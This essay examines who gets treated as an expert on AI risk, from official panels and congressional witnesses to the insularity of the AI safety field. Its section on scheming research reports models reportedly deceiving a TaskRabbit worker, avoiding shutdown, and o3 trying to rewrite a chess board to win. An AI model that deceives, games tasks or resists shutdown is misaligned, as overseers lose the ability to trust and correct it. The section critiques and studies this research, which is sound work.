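Countries that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, commissioned a regular review of research on advanced AI and its risks. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had 33 writers besides Bengio:

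| Affiliation | Writers |
|---|---|
| University | 14 |
| Think tank, nonprofit or other small research organisation | 12 |
| Public or academic research institute | 4 |
| None ("independent") | 2 |
| Government research agency | 1 |

None of the 33 listed a frontier lab as their employer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among 18 industry reviewers of a draft, but the writers decided which comments to accept. One of the two independents, Stephen Clare, was a lead writer, so someone can help run the most official review of the subject without a current institutional affiliation. The list of contributors doesn't include degrees, so it can't be used to count doctorates.

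The 24 senior advisers, who also reviewed the draft, are a more prominent group. Seventeen work at universities, and they include Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio.

Governments separately nominate an expert advisory panel, and they seem to have looked for something other than academic standing. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page listed 31 panel members as of July 2025. Three had the job title of professor, and a fourth was an "academic". About two thirds worked for a government, a public agency or an international organisation. The American nominee was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, and Japan chose an executive at Sony. A government may reasonably prefer someone who can explain the findings to ministers over someone who could have written them. Twenty-nine countries nominated people for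 the 2026 edition, but the United States was not among them.

### The UN panel

Anyone could apply to join the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN received more than 2,600 applications for 40 places, an acceptance rate of about 1.5 per cent, which is lower than that of MATS. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Secretary-General Guterres then proposed the 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

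Expertise was only one of the criteria. The UN also wanted a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, and gave weight to government nominations. It allowed no more than two members of any nationality, so American applicants were competing with one another for at most two places.

The short biographies in the UN's *Panel Members* allow a rough count:

| Among the 40 members | Number |
|---|---|
| Professors of any rank, including one adjunct | 27 |
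| Biography mentions a doctorate or the title "Dr" | 14 |
| Current post at a company | 8 |
| Women | 19 |
| Nationalities | 37 |

The second figure is far too low because most of the biographies, even Bengio's, leave out degrees. The eight people with company posts include staff from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The 37 nationalities also make the panel look more geographically spread out than it is. The members from Senegal, Egypt, Nigeria and Saint Kitts and Nevis work at Princeton, ETH Zurich, Dalhousie in Canada and Washington University in St. Louis. They may know a lot about how AI affects their home countries, but they reached the panel through North American and European universities.

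The clearest exception to the academic pattern is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner whom the members elected co-chair alongside Bengio. She is now a professor at Columbia, but her reputation comes from journalism.

### Independence as a credential

The rules for a third panel, which advises the European Union on enforcing its AI Act, do mention a doctorate. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for a PhD "OR equivalent experience", along with "proven scientific impact". It also excluded anyone employed by an AI provider or under contract to one, which rules out DeepMind researchers, although they can sit on the UN panel.

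The European Commission appointed 60 advisers, most of them academics. The group also includes Adam Gleave, Marius Hobbhahn and Jacob Hilton, who run the small safety nonprofits FAR.AI, Apollo Research and the Alignment Research Center. Their appointment suggests that such nonprofits are now respected enough to supply official advisers.

Excluding company staff shuts out the people who know most about the newest models. As a compromise, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a core committee with no direct ties to industry or government, and up to three people with industry ties in each working group. The UN instead let company employees become full members and required all members to disclose their interests.

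But it did not publish the disclosures with the panel's first report. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that readers could see who funded the panel but not the amounts, the conditions or the members' own interests. They also noted that the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research agendas of some prominent members, but said this was not evidence of capture. Without a record of how the panel chose its topics, outsiders can't tell whether members stressed catastrophic risk because they study it or study it because they think it matters most.

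In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the two companies. The European Commission, by contrast, publishes a declaration of interests for each of its 60 experts.

Agreement among these bodies is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people are involved in more than one of them. Bengio sits on all three. Two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and a third, Balaraman Ravindran, was India's nominee to its advisory panel.

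### Who testifies before Congress

In the US Congress, committee members and their staff list possible witnesses for a hearing, and the chair makes the final choice. Members of the minority party can call their own witnesses on at least one day. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You collected the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. A quarter were federal officials, 17 per cent came from business, 8 per cent came from think tanks and universities combined, and 3 per cent were private citizens.

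Ban and colleagues classified witnesses by affiliation partly because a committee can easily see affiliation, whereas a witness's views or depth of knowledge may be hard to find out in advance. Employers have much the same problem when they read CVs.

Committees call more witnesses from think tanks and universities while they are still exploring a subject. Once they have a bill to promote, they turn more to trade associations, unions and membership groups, which can show that the bill has support. Committees also invite more outside researchers when the president belongs to the other party, because they then trust federal officials less.

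In 1995 a new Republican majority closed Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science. Ban and colleagues found that the committees that had relied most on Congress's own experts then invited far fewer technical witnesses, apparently because staff need some expertise to know which experts to call.

Their data ends before ChatGPT. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Ten of the witnesses represented the technology industry. Leach gives the total number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, so the industry's share was either just under half or a little under two thirds.

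A senior post at a company clearly works as a credential here. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and dropped out of university, was a star witness at the first hearing. The last hearing was devoted to insiders, including William Saunders, who left a PhD before joining OpenAI, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member whose graduate degree is in security studies. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) lists five witnesses at a House hearing in June 2023. Four had the title "Dr", and the fifth was the chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face.

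Think tanks are another route to being consulted as an expert. A witness from the free-market R Street Institute testified at three House hearings on AI in three months of 2025, on competition with China, state regulation and the government's own use of AI. Once staff know that somebody can explain AI clearly in five minutes, they can easily ask that person again. Government service helps too. The Office of Rep. Dave Min described Mark Beall, who spoke to members of the House about AI and national security, as a former Pentagon official rather than as a scientist.

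Lawmakers don't always take the advice of the experts they invite to testify. Bengio and Russell testified before the Senate after signing a 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, acknowledged that experts had asked for a pause but said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

Leach also found that senators repeated witnesses' claims without the caveats. Altman had told them that OpenAI's systems couldn't yet help cure cancer, but that he hoped later ones would. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among the productive uses of AI. Leach is openly critical of the industry and picked quotations to illustrate themes, so the paper doesn't establish how often this happened. But it could plausibly happen whenever the listener can't judge the claim.

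People also influence AI policy outside public hearings by lobbying, which doesn't require scientific credentials. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

### Whom reporters call

Reporters have less time than committee staff and need sources they can reach quickly. In 2018 Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles about AI in six British news outlets. About a third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice the share from academia. The study is old, and AI coverage then was mostly about products.

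Since then the press has found a new kind of source in researchers who quit AI companies. When the UN appointed its panel, Euronews (2026) covered the news alongside the departures of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig from OpenAI. Sharma had written in an open letter that "the world is in peril", and Hitzig had told the New York Times of "deep reservations" about OpenAI's strategy. People who resign have seen the company from inside, and they have given up a good salary, which is some evidence that they mean what they say. But thousands of their colleagues stayed, which isn't newsworthy, so a reader who counts resignations will get a distorted idea of what lab employees think.

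### Famous names and missing degrees

Warnings about AI got far more attention in 2023, when Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers and then he and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been making versions of most of these arguments for well over a decade, but critics could not easily dismiss Hinton as someone who didn't understand neural networks.

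Critics of Yudkowsky often point out that he has no degree, and some treat that as enough of an answer to his argument that AI will almost certainly cause human extinction. His lack of a degree doesn't matter to a reader who can follow the argument, since its quality doesn't depend on who made it. A reader who can't follow it can reasonably rely on credentials, but to be consistent must also give weight to Hinton and Bengio, who have the credentials and think AI might cause human extinction, although neither shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

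Eminent people also disagree. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists Bengio, Hinton and Russell as public supporters of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models, and Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li as public opponents. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so the three winners split two to one on the bill.

How much should a signature count? Suppose a minister thinks a warning has a 10 per cent chance of being right. An eminent researcher would sign it 60 per cent of the time if it were right, and 20 per cent of the time if it were wrong. Each independent signature then triples the odds, and each refusal halves them:

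| What the eminent researchers do | Chance that the warning is right |
|---|---|
| One signs | 25% |
| Two sign, each after judging the evidence alone | 50% |
| Two sign, but the second just follows the first | 25% |
| Two sign and one refuses, all independently | 33% |

Campaigns tend to hide the information in the last two rows. An open letter doesn't list who declined to sign, and many signatories share friends and have read the same papers.

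Experts can also have interests that readers don't know about. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) discusses an article by seventeen experts on how to regulate AI. Five of them, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, didn't disclose their ties to companies in the article. Their arguments may still have been good, but readers relying on their standing as scientists would have wanted to know about those ties.

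### Whether experts can forecast AI risk

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who disagreed about a lot, concluded in 2009 that expert intuition deserves trust only when the subject is regular enough to learn and the expert has had plenty of practice with quick feedback. A machine learning researcher who guesses whether a training method will work meets both conditions, which is why Gleave values a supervisor's weekly judgments. But nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting whether AI will destroy civilisation.

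In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. They asked others a similar question, when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the even-odds date was 2116. A group whose forecast moves by 69 years with the wording doesn't have a firm view of the timing. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a one in ten chance of extinction or something equally bad. This makes it hard to call the worry fringe, though the estimate may be wrong.

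Good forecasters without technical credentials might judge AI risk better than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

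Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. Superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025, so both forecasts were much too late, though the experts were closer. This supports relying on technical knowledge to predict what AI will be able to do, but less so to predict extinction, because a person can be right about the pace of progress and wrong about whether people will keep control.

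Technical experts may also not have studied the question. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", a basic argument for worrying about AI, which holds that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who were least worried tended to know least about such ideas, perhaps because learning the arguments persuades people, or because people who already worry look them up. Either way, a professor of machine learning who has never encountered an argument has little authority on whether it is sound.

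A credential is good evidence that someone is right when they claim a model can find software vulnerabilities, but much weaker evidence when they estimate the probability of doom. To judge that estimate, it makes more sense to ask whether they have studied the arguments and how their earlier predictions turned out. Some people without degrees would do better on both counts than some famous professors.

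### The case for other voices

Some campaigners think the search for better experts is a mistake. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field spent years talking to executives and officials in private and left the public to lobbyists and populists. Politicians respond to voters, who worry about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. Alex McCoy, who works on building a left-wing coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the field's concerns "will be left out" if it doesn't take politics seriously. He wants the people most affected to lead, because they will fight hardest.

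John Sherman worked in television for decades and knew nothing about AI until he read an article by Yudkowsky in TIME. He now runs a nonprofit that explains the risk of extinction to ordinary people, and wants "an army of surrogates" who will talk about it in their own communities. Akshyae Singh co-founded an eight-week fellowship for people who make videos for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Neither job requires a doctorate, and having one might well be a disadvantage.

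The commentator Anton Leicht opposes a popular movement because he thinks a clumsy campaign could ruin expert credibility, which he considers one of the field's strongest assets. He also expects a broad coalition to drop extinction in favour of more popular causes, such as a moratorium on data centres, which don't necessarily make good policy. Sherman's career offers some evidence for the worry about credibility. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run public engagement and parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He has said he regrets the wording.

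An experiment on a different subject supports Leicht's view that credibility is fragile. In 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. Floyd Zhang later told some of the 4,260 Americans in the experiment about the endorsement. Trump supporters who were told trusted Nature less and were less willing to read its articles on Covid vaccines. Scientists who join a political coalition could lose part of their audience in the same way.

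His second worry has less support. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Those who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about harms such as bias and job losses. People can evidently hold both worries at once, though a legislature with time for only one bill may have to choose. Hoes and Gilardi didn't vary who gave the warning, so their results don't show whether it works better from Hinton than from a nurse or a truck driver. To test that, researchers would have to change only the speaker, as Huber did with the finance paper.

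Non-experts also know things that experts don't. A content moderator in Nairobi can describe the work better than a professor can, and a parent can say what rules they would accept for a child's chatbot. But that experience doesn't equip either of them to judge how likely a model is to deceive its developers. Leicht's argument is strong for technical claims, where a confident error would be embarrassing, but weak for questions about what the public wants.

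So far the popular movement has had little chance to do harm or good. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll that Transformer cites. But some people who once relied on persuading insiders have changed their minds. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at the protest, and he and Yudkowsky had met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February.

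## Whether narrow entry changes what the field believes

Critics of AI safety's entry filters worry partly about how they might affect the field's ideas. They argue that the people who get in are alike and then mostly hire, fund, cite and debate one another, a tendency the critics call insularity. As a result, they say, some ideas get too little scrutiny and others get more support than they deserve. Any of these claims could be true while the next is false, since people with similar backgrounds may argue fiercely, and a group that talks mostly to itself may still be right.

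### How alike the entrants are

The first link has reasonable support. Three in five people in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. *From paperclips to bombs* reports that 56.5 per cent of LessWrong users worked in computing, 67.1 per cent were atheists and 63.9 per cent favoured consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Many of those users don't work on AI safety, so the LessWrong figures describe the people the field recruits from better than the people already in it.

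Shared training can also narrow the methods people use. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less than the others did, and to collaborate less across disciplines. Bo and colleagues fear a repeat of what happened with explainable AI, where researchers built tools to explain a model's outputs and assumed the explanations would help people use the model well. Later experiments found that explanations could make people trust the model too much, and a psychologist might have suggested running those experiments earlier.

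About two thirds of the people surveyed had a PhD or were doing one, so demanding more doctorates wouldn't necessarily broaden the field. The survey was unpaid and recruited mainly through one conference, and those who agreed to an interview were probably keener on human research than most.

Programmes may also select for opinions. At MATS, applicants who agreed with a reference ordering of AI risks were much more likely to get in. A filter like this can create a strong consensus if several gatekeepers apply it in turn. Suppose applicants are evenly split between two views, and a fellowship admits 15 per cent of those who hold the first and 5 per cent of those who hold the second. Three quarters of the fellows will hold the first view. If employers then hire from among the fellows and favour that view by the same ratio, 90 per cent of the people they hire will hold it.

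Nobody in this example has changed their mind or learned anything. If the first view is the better-informed one, the filter is working as intended. If it isn't, a newcomer who sees nine in ten colleagues agree will probably take that as evidence for the view, although the agreement mostly reflects how gatekeepers chose those colleagues.

### An ethnography of the field

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) examines how the field sustains its ideas. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton wrote it as an ethnography, a close study of how a group of people live and work. Ahmed described the research in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. The team began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed before his company went bankrupt. They also studied 80,000 Hours,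 and Ahmed interviewed people in the field.

They concluded that effective altruists, people who study existential risk and AI safety researchers had merged into one "epistemic community", with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They described four activities that sustain it:

- **Forums and careers advice** bring people in. A student might read *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, join a campus group, and then find work at an AI company.
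- **Forecasting** produces estimates of when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, which reporters and officials can quote.
- **Research** often appears on the community's own forums without peer review, and other members build on it quickly.
- **Prize competitions** pay people to work on questions that the funders consider important.

Members then take these ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed told Overthink that most recruits had studied a handful of subjects, mainly computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics and physics, with some philosophy, and had read the same few books. Most of her interviewees struck her as earnest, but some did not consider themselves effective altruists, and she had met people who said this while wearing the movement's merchandise.

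The ethnography is good evidence that a close community exists and recruits through its own channels, but weaker evidence about AI safety as a whole. Anyone who starts from an effective altruist grantmaker will find many people close to effective altruism, and may miss a computer scientist who works on safety with ordinary university funding. Most fields also have their own summer schools, prizes and preprints. To show that these activities had distorted beliefs in AI safety, researchers would have to compare AI safety with a field that recruits more widely.

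Ahmed later argued, in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, that the community's ideas reach the public through fellowships that place journalists in major newsrooms. She also pointed out that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI came from AI safety. That is surely far more than the field's share of AI researchers. But TIME doesn't claim to pick a representative sample, so the figure shows that the field is influential, not whether it deserves to be.

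### The gap between safety and ethics

The second link in the chain is the claim that people inside the field mostly work with one another. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* by measuring how often safety researchers co-author papers with AI ethics researchers, who focus on present harms such as bias and surveillance.

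The researchers searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for words associated with safety or ethics, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by its balance of safety and ethics words, and each author by their papers. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written a paper together. In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. If the two groups were about equal in size and authors chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about half.

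However, 51 per cent of the authors in the network had a mixed score. Roytburg and Miller say the collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one subject, but that can't be right. By their definitions, someone who writes only pure safety papers could never share one with someone who writes only pure ethics papers, so the share of collaborations within one camp would have to be 100 per cent. They seem to have assigned mixed authors to one camp or the other, and they don't explain how.

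The method also gives co-authors similar scores, and two people who write all their papers together get the same score whatever their training. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with versions in which they shuffled the labels among authors. Shuffling removes this similarity between co-authors, so the comparison can't show how much of the 83.1 per cent comes from it.

Their other well-known result is about the people who connect the two camps. According to the abstract, 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections, but the figure in the results table is for authors. The 5 per cent of authors with the most co-authors appear on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher.

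| | Real network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains that pass through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Nearly all the concentration remains when the labels are random, so it mostly reflects a few people having a great many co-authors. The last row is better evidence of a divide. Even so, only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers were within five steps of each other, so an ethics researcher was slightly closer to a typical safety researcher than to another typical ethics researcher. Among pairs of safety researchers, the figure was 23.6 per cent.

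None of this measures gatekeeping, because people choose co-authors for their skills, and a safety researcher could read ethics papers every week without writing one. A network of published papers also doesn't show whom either camp turned away. Roytburg and Miller required two papers per author, which excluded 78 per cent of the authors they had found, including most newcomers. They also excluded preprints and forum posts, where much of AI safety's discussion takes place. Researchers who publish only on LessWrong may be more insular than those who go to conferences, so the study could understate the divide as well as exaggerate it.

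### Interpretability and the Bay Area

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who also worry about AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has written of finding the Bay Area's effective altruists "intellectually dissatisfying" on AI risk since starting a PhD at Berkeley. Hendrycks thought they had more ego than skill, deferred too much to one another, and had tended to theorise about deep learning when they could have run experiments. For a long time, though, they were "the only game in town", and Hendrycks hoped AI safety would outgrow effective altruism.

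One person replied that a paper Hendrycks had linked to supported the opposite complaint. The paper suggested that many safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure progress, did little to help with alignment. The person thought this was because researchers had built tests before working out what a better score would mean, and that the field therefore needed more armchair thinking.

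According to Transformer, Hendrycks has also called the surge of interest in interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described the incentives more cheerfully in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

This is plausible, because a few funders and companies pay for so much of the field. But interpretability would probably have attracted newcomers anyway, because it is one of the easiest subjects to take up without an affiliation.

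Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its interpretability work, according to Transformer. This shows that a leading team could change its mind, though it doesn't prove that interpretability had too much support. More outside criticism might have led the team to do so sooner.

### Scheming models and signing chimpanzees

The dispute over "scheming" is a better test of whether narrow entry changes what the field believes, because the critics describe both a closed community and the mistakes it might cause. An AI system schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

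A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Researchers collected stories like this without asking how often apes would produce an apt combination by chance. The Columbia psychologist Herbert Terrace also taught signs to a chimpanzee, which he named Nim Chimpsky, but he recorded the sessions and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longer "sentences" were mostly strings of requests, such as a 16-sign string in which he repeatedly asked for an orange. Funders withdrew after Terrace published his results.

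Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, found similar weaknesses in research on scheming:

| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
| Reliance on anecdotes | GPT-4 was said to have tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, but a researcher suggested the site and did the browsing |
| Poor controls | Researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and it did, as any obedient model would |
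| Unclear theory | Models with conflicting instructions sometimes avoided shutting down, but might waver just as much between two desserts |
| Exaggerated language | One preprint used the word "pretending" or a close variant 137 times |

They accepted some results, including that OpenAI's o3 model often cheated at chess. It tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its games against a powerful opponent. They also said they wanted better methods because they took the risk seriously. Their criticisms apply to work published by mid-2025, when some researchers had already begun using better controls and registering their analyses in advance.

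Summerfield and colleagues' explanation for the weaknesses is close to the insularity argument. They say a small, overlapping set of authors from a "tight-knit community" wrote most of the papers, and that many of these authors already expected very powerful AI soon. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies had been through formal peer review. But they didn't count the overlaps or check whether outsiders studying the same question made fewer mistakes.

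The ape research suggests that better methods matter more than new members. Terrace was an insider who had hoped the apes could talk, and he found the error by keeping full records. Academic credentials didn't protect the field from that error, since psychologists at leading universities were among the enthusiasts. The critics of scheming research were hardly outsiders either, since they came from the AI Security Institute, one of the biggest recruiters in AI safety.

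### What defenders say

Defenders of the field say certain ideas dominate it because they are good. In one exchange among effective altruists, a participant complained that anyone who challenged the orthogonality thesis (the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal) needed an unusually strong case to be received warmly. Others replied that Yudkowsky's readers love disagreeing with him. They also cited an essay by William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, that readers praised even though most rejected its conclusion.

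Discussions also make more progress when people share some assumptions. A researcher who has heard the same objection 50 times will learn little from hearing it again, and many critics haven't read the basic arguments. But if a forum welcomes only people who accept its premises, its members will get much better at debating the details than at noticing a mistake in the premises.

A second defence is that "the community" is several groups. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more disagreement with the field's standard views than expected. Some of the divisions are bitter. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong has said that he took steps to get the effective altruism community to shut down or disappear. He argued that his organisation and MIRI had little in common with Constellation or Open Philanthropy, which was not allowed to fund his organisation.

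A critic compared AI safety groups that claim to be separate to an Episcopalian insisting on having nothing to do with Baptists. The differences are real but look small from outside, and the groups often support the same research and legislation. The critic suggested judging how divided the groups are by how fiercely they fight and how many policies they share. By that standard, AI safety seems much more divided over strategy than over whether advanced AI could be catastrophic. A funder or employer from one group may therefore give a fair hearing to a rival plan for preventing catastrophe, but not to someone who thinks the subject is a distraction.

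Small groups can also move fast, since people who know each other can skip the vetting and the wait for reviewers.

### When talking less helps

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between two methods. Each scientist uses the method that seems better, sees the results of the colleagues they are connected to, and updates their beliefs. In the simulations, groups in which everyone sees everyone else's results agree sooner than less connected groups, but are more likely to agree on the worse method.

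In a small example, three teams each try a new method ten times. It works 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the old one. The teams don't know this, and they abandon the new method if they see it work less than half the time.

| | Teams share results | Teams work alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trials each team sees | 30 | 10 |
| Chance that a particular team gives up | 10% | 17% |
| Chance that at least one team gives up | 10% | 42% |
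| Chance that all three give up | 10% | 0.5% |

Sharing makes each team less likely to be wrong, but when they are wrong, they all make the same mistake. Once they have all abandoned the better method, nobody produces the evidence that would revive it. Teams working alone almost never all abandon it, though one of them will often waste time on the inferior method until it hears from the others.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that talking less helps scientists only under certain conditions, mainly when the methods are close in quality and the scientists are few and have little data. Much of alignment research arguably fits these conditions, because it is hard to tell which approaches will work on systems that don't exist yet.

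The model gives some support to the worry that AI safety researchers in Berkeley are too closely connected, but it also counts against merging AI safety and AI ethics into one conversation. Some distance between the two fields could preserve alternative ideas, as long as researchers in each eventually read the other's findings.

### Whether diverse groups solve problems better

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a more direct case for variety in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). Imagine four designs for a safety test, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Ana can turn either of the two worst designs into the third, but can't improve it further. Ben can do nothing with the two worst designs, but knows how to turn the third into the fourth. Each group starts from a randomly chosen design:

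| Group | Average result |
|---|---|
| Ben alone | 2.75 |
| Ana alone | 3.25 |
| Ana and someone who thinks exactly like her | 3.25 |
| Ana and Ben | 4 |

Ana is the better problem-solver, but an employer who already has Ana gains more from hiring Ben than from hiring a second Ana. Hong and Page proved a general version of this result. It assumes that nobody can always solve the problem alone, and that for any solution short of the best, somebody in the pool can improve it. If the pool is large enough, a sufficiently large group chosen at random will then almost certainly beat an equally large group of the best individuals.

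The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the conclusion of Hong and Page's theorem is built into its assumptions. In a large enough pool, the best individuals are all copies of the same person, so the theorem effectively compares a group of identical people with a group that contains everybody. The random group wins because Hong and Page assumed that somebody in it could always improve on the current solution until the group reached the best one. Hong and Page had also run simulations without identical copies, in which random groups won by a small margin, but these didn't persuade Thompson.

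The model also assumes that everyone recognises a better solution when they see one, and this assumption may matter more for AI safety. Safety and ethics researchers often disagree about which harms matter most, so bringing them together could lead to a long argument without improving the solution. Variety also helps only if people think differently about the problem. A physicist from Toronto and a programmer from Berkeley who learned about AI risk from the same forum may both think like Ana, while two people from the same university may not.

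### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to change how the field does research without worrying about who does it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification and a careful account of uncertainty. Funders and journals would score papers against the code, and researchers could keep dangerous or commercially sensitive details from the public while showing them to approved checkers. In a pilot, Navaie examined ten alignment papers:

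| Practice | Papers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Discusses remaining risks or limitations | 9 |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 |
| Cites independent verification of its main claim | 0 |

A new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself, because other people need time to do one, so the last row is less damning than it looks. None out of ten is also compatible with a true rate of up to 28 per cent. Navaie did the coding alone and is now working on a larger sample with a second coder. The pilot didn't compare these papers with other machine learning papers, so it can't show that insularity caused the result.

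In a separate test on eight papers, scorers using the code mostly agreed with each other, which shows that people can apply it consistently. Navaie proposes later trials to test whether it would lead to more reliable research. A lab that adopted the code alone might publish more slowly than its rivals, so Navaie suggests ways for institutions to adopt it together.

Outside review would bring in people who don't share the field's assumptions. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks with mixed review panels, and tests that measure both safety and fairness, but they offer no evidence that these would work. The Harvard experiment with 90-minute meetings measured grant applications, not the quality of anyone's beliefs. The 2022 forecasting tournament barely reduced the disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters.

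Outsiders may be more useful for checking specific experiments than for debating the future of humanity. A psychologist can notice that a study of scheming has no control group without having an opinion on human extinction. This kind of review also takes much less of an expert's time.

Blinded selection, where gatekeepers judge applications without seeing names, universities or employers, has better evidence behind it. Experiments in peer review show that hiding names can reduce the advantage of prestige, though not that it widens the range of ideas. Applicants' opinions usually remain visible in their answers, so selectors can still choose people who agree with them. Blinding would also deprive employers of the references they rely on.

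A fellowship would have to change what it rewards to widen the range of ideas. It could ask applicants for their best argument against a view that most of its mentors hold, and have someone who rejects that view grade the answers. It could then admit some people on that grade alone and, a few years later, have judges compare their work with that of the other fellows without knowing how anyone was admitted.
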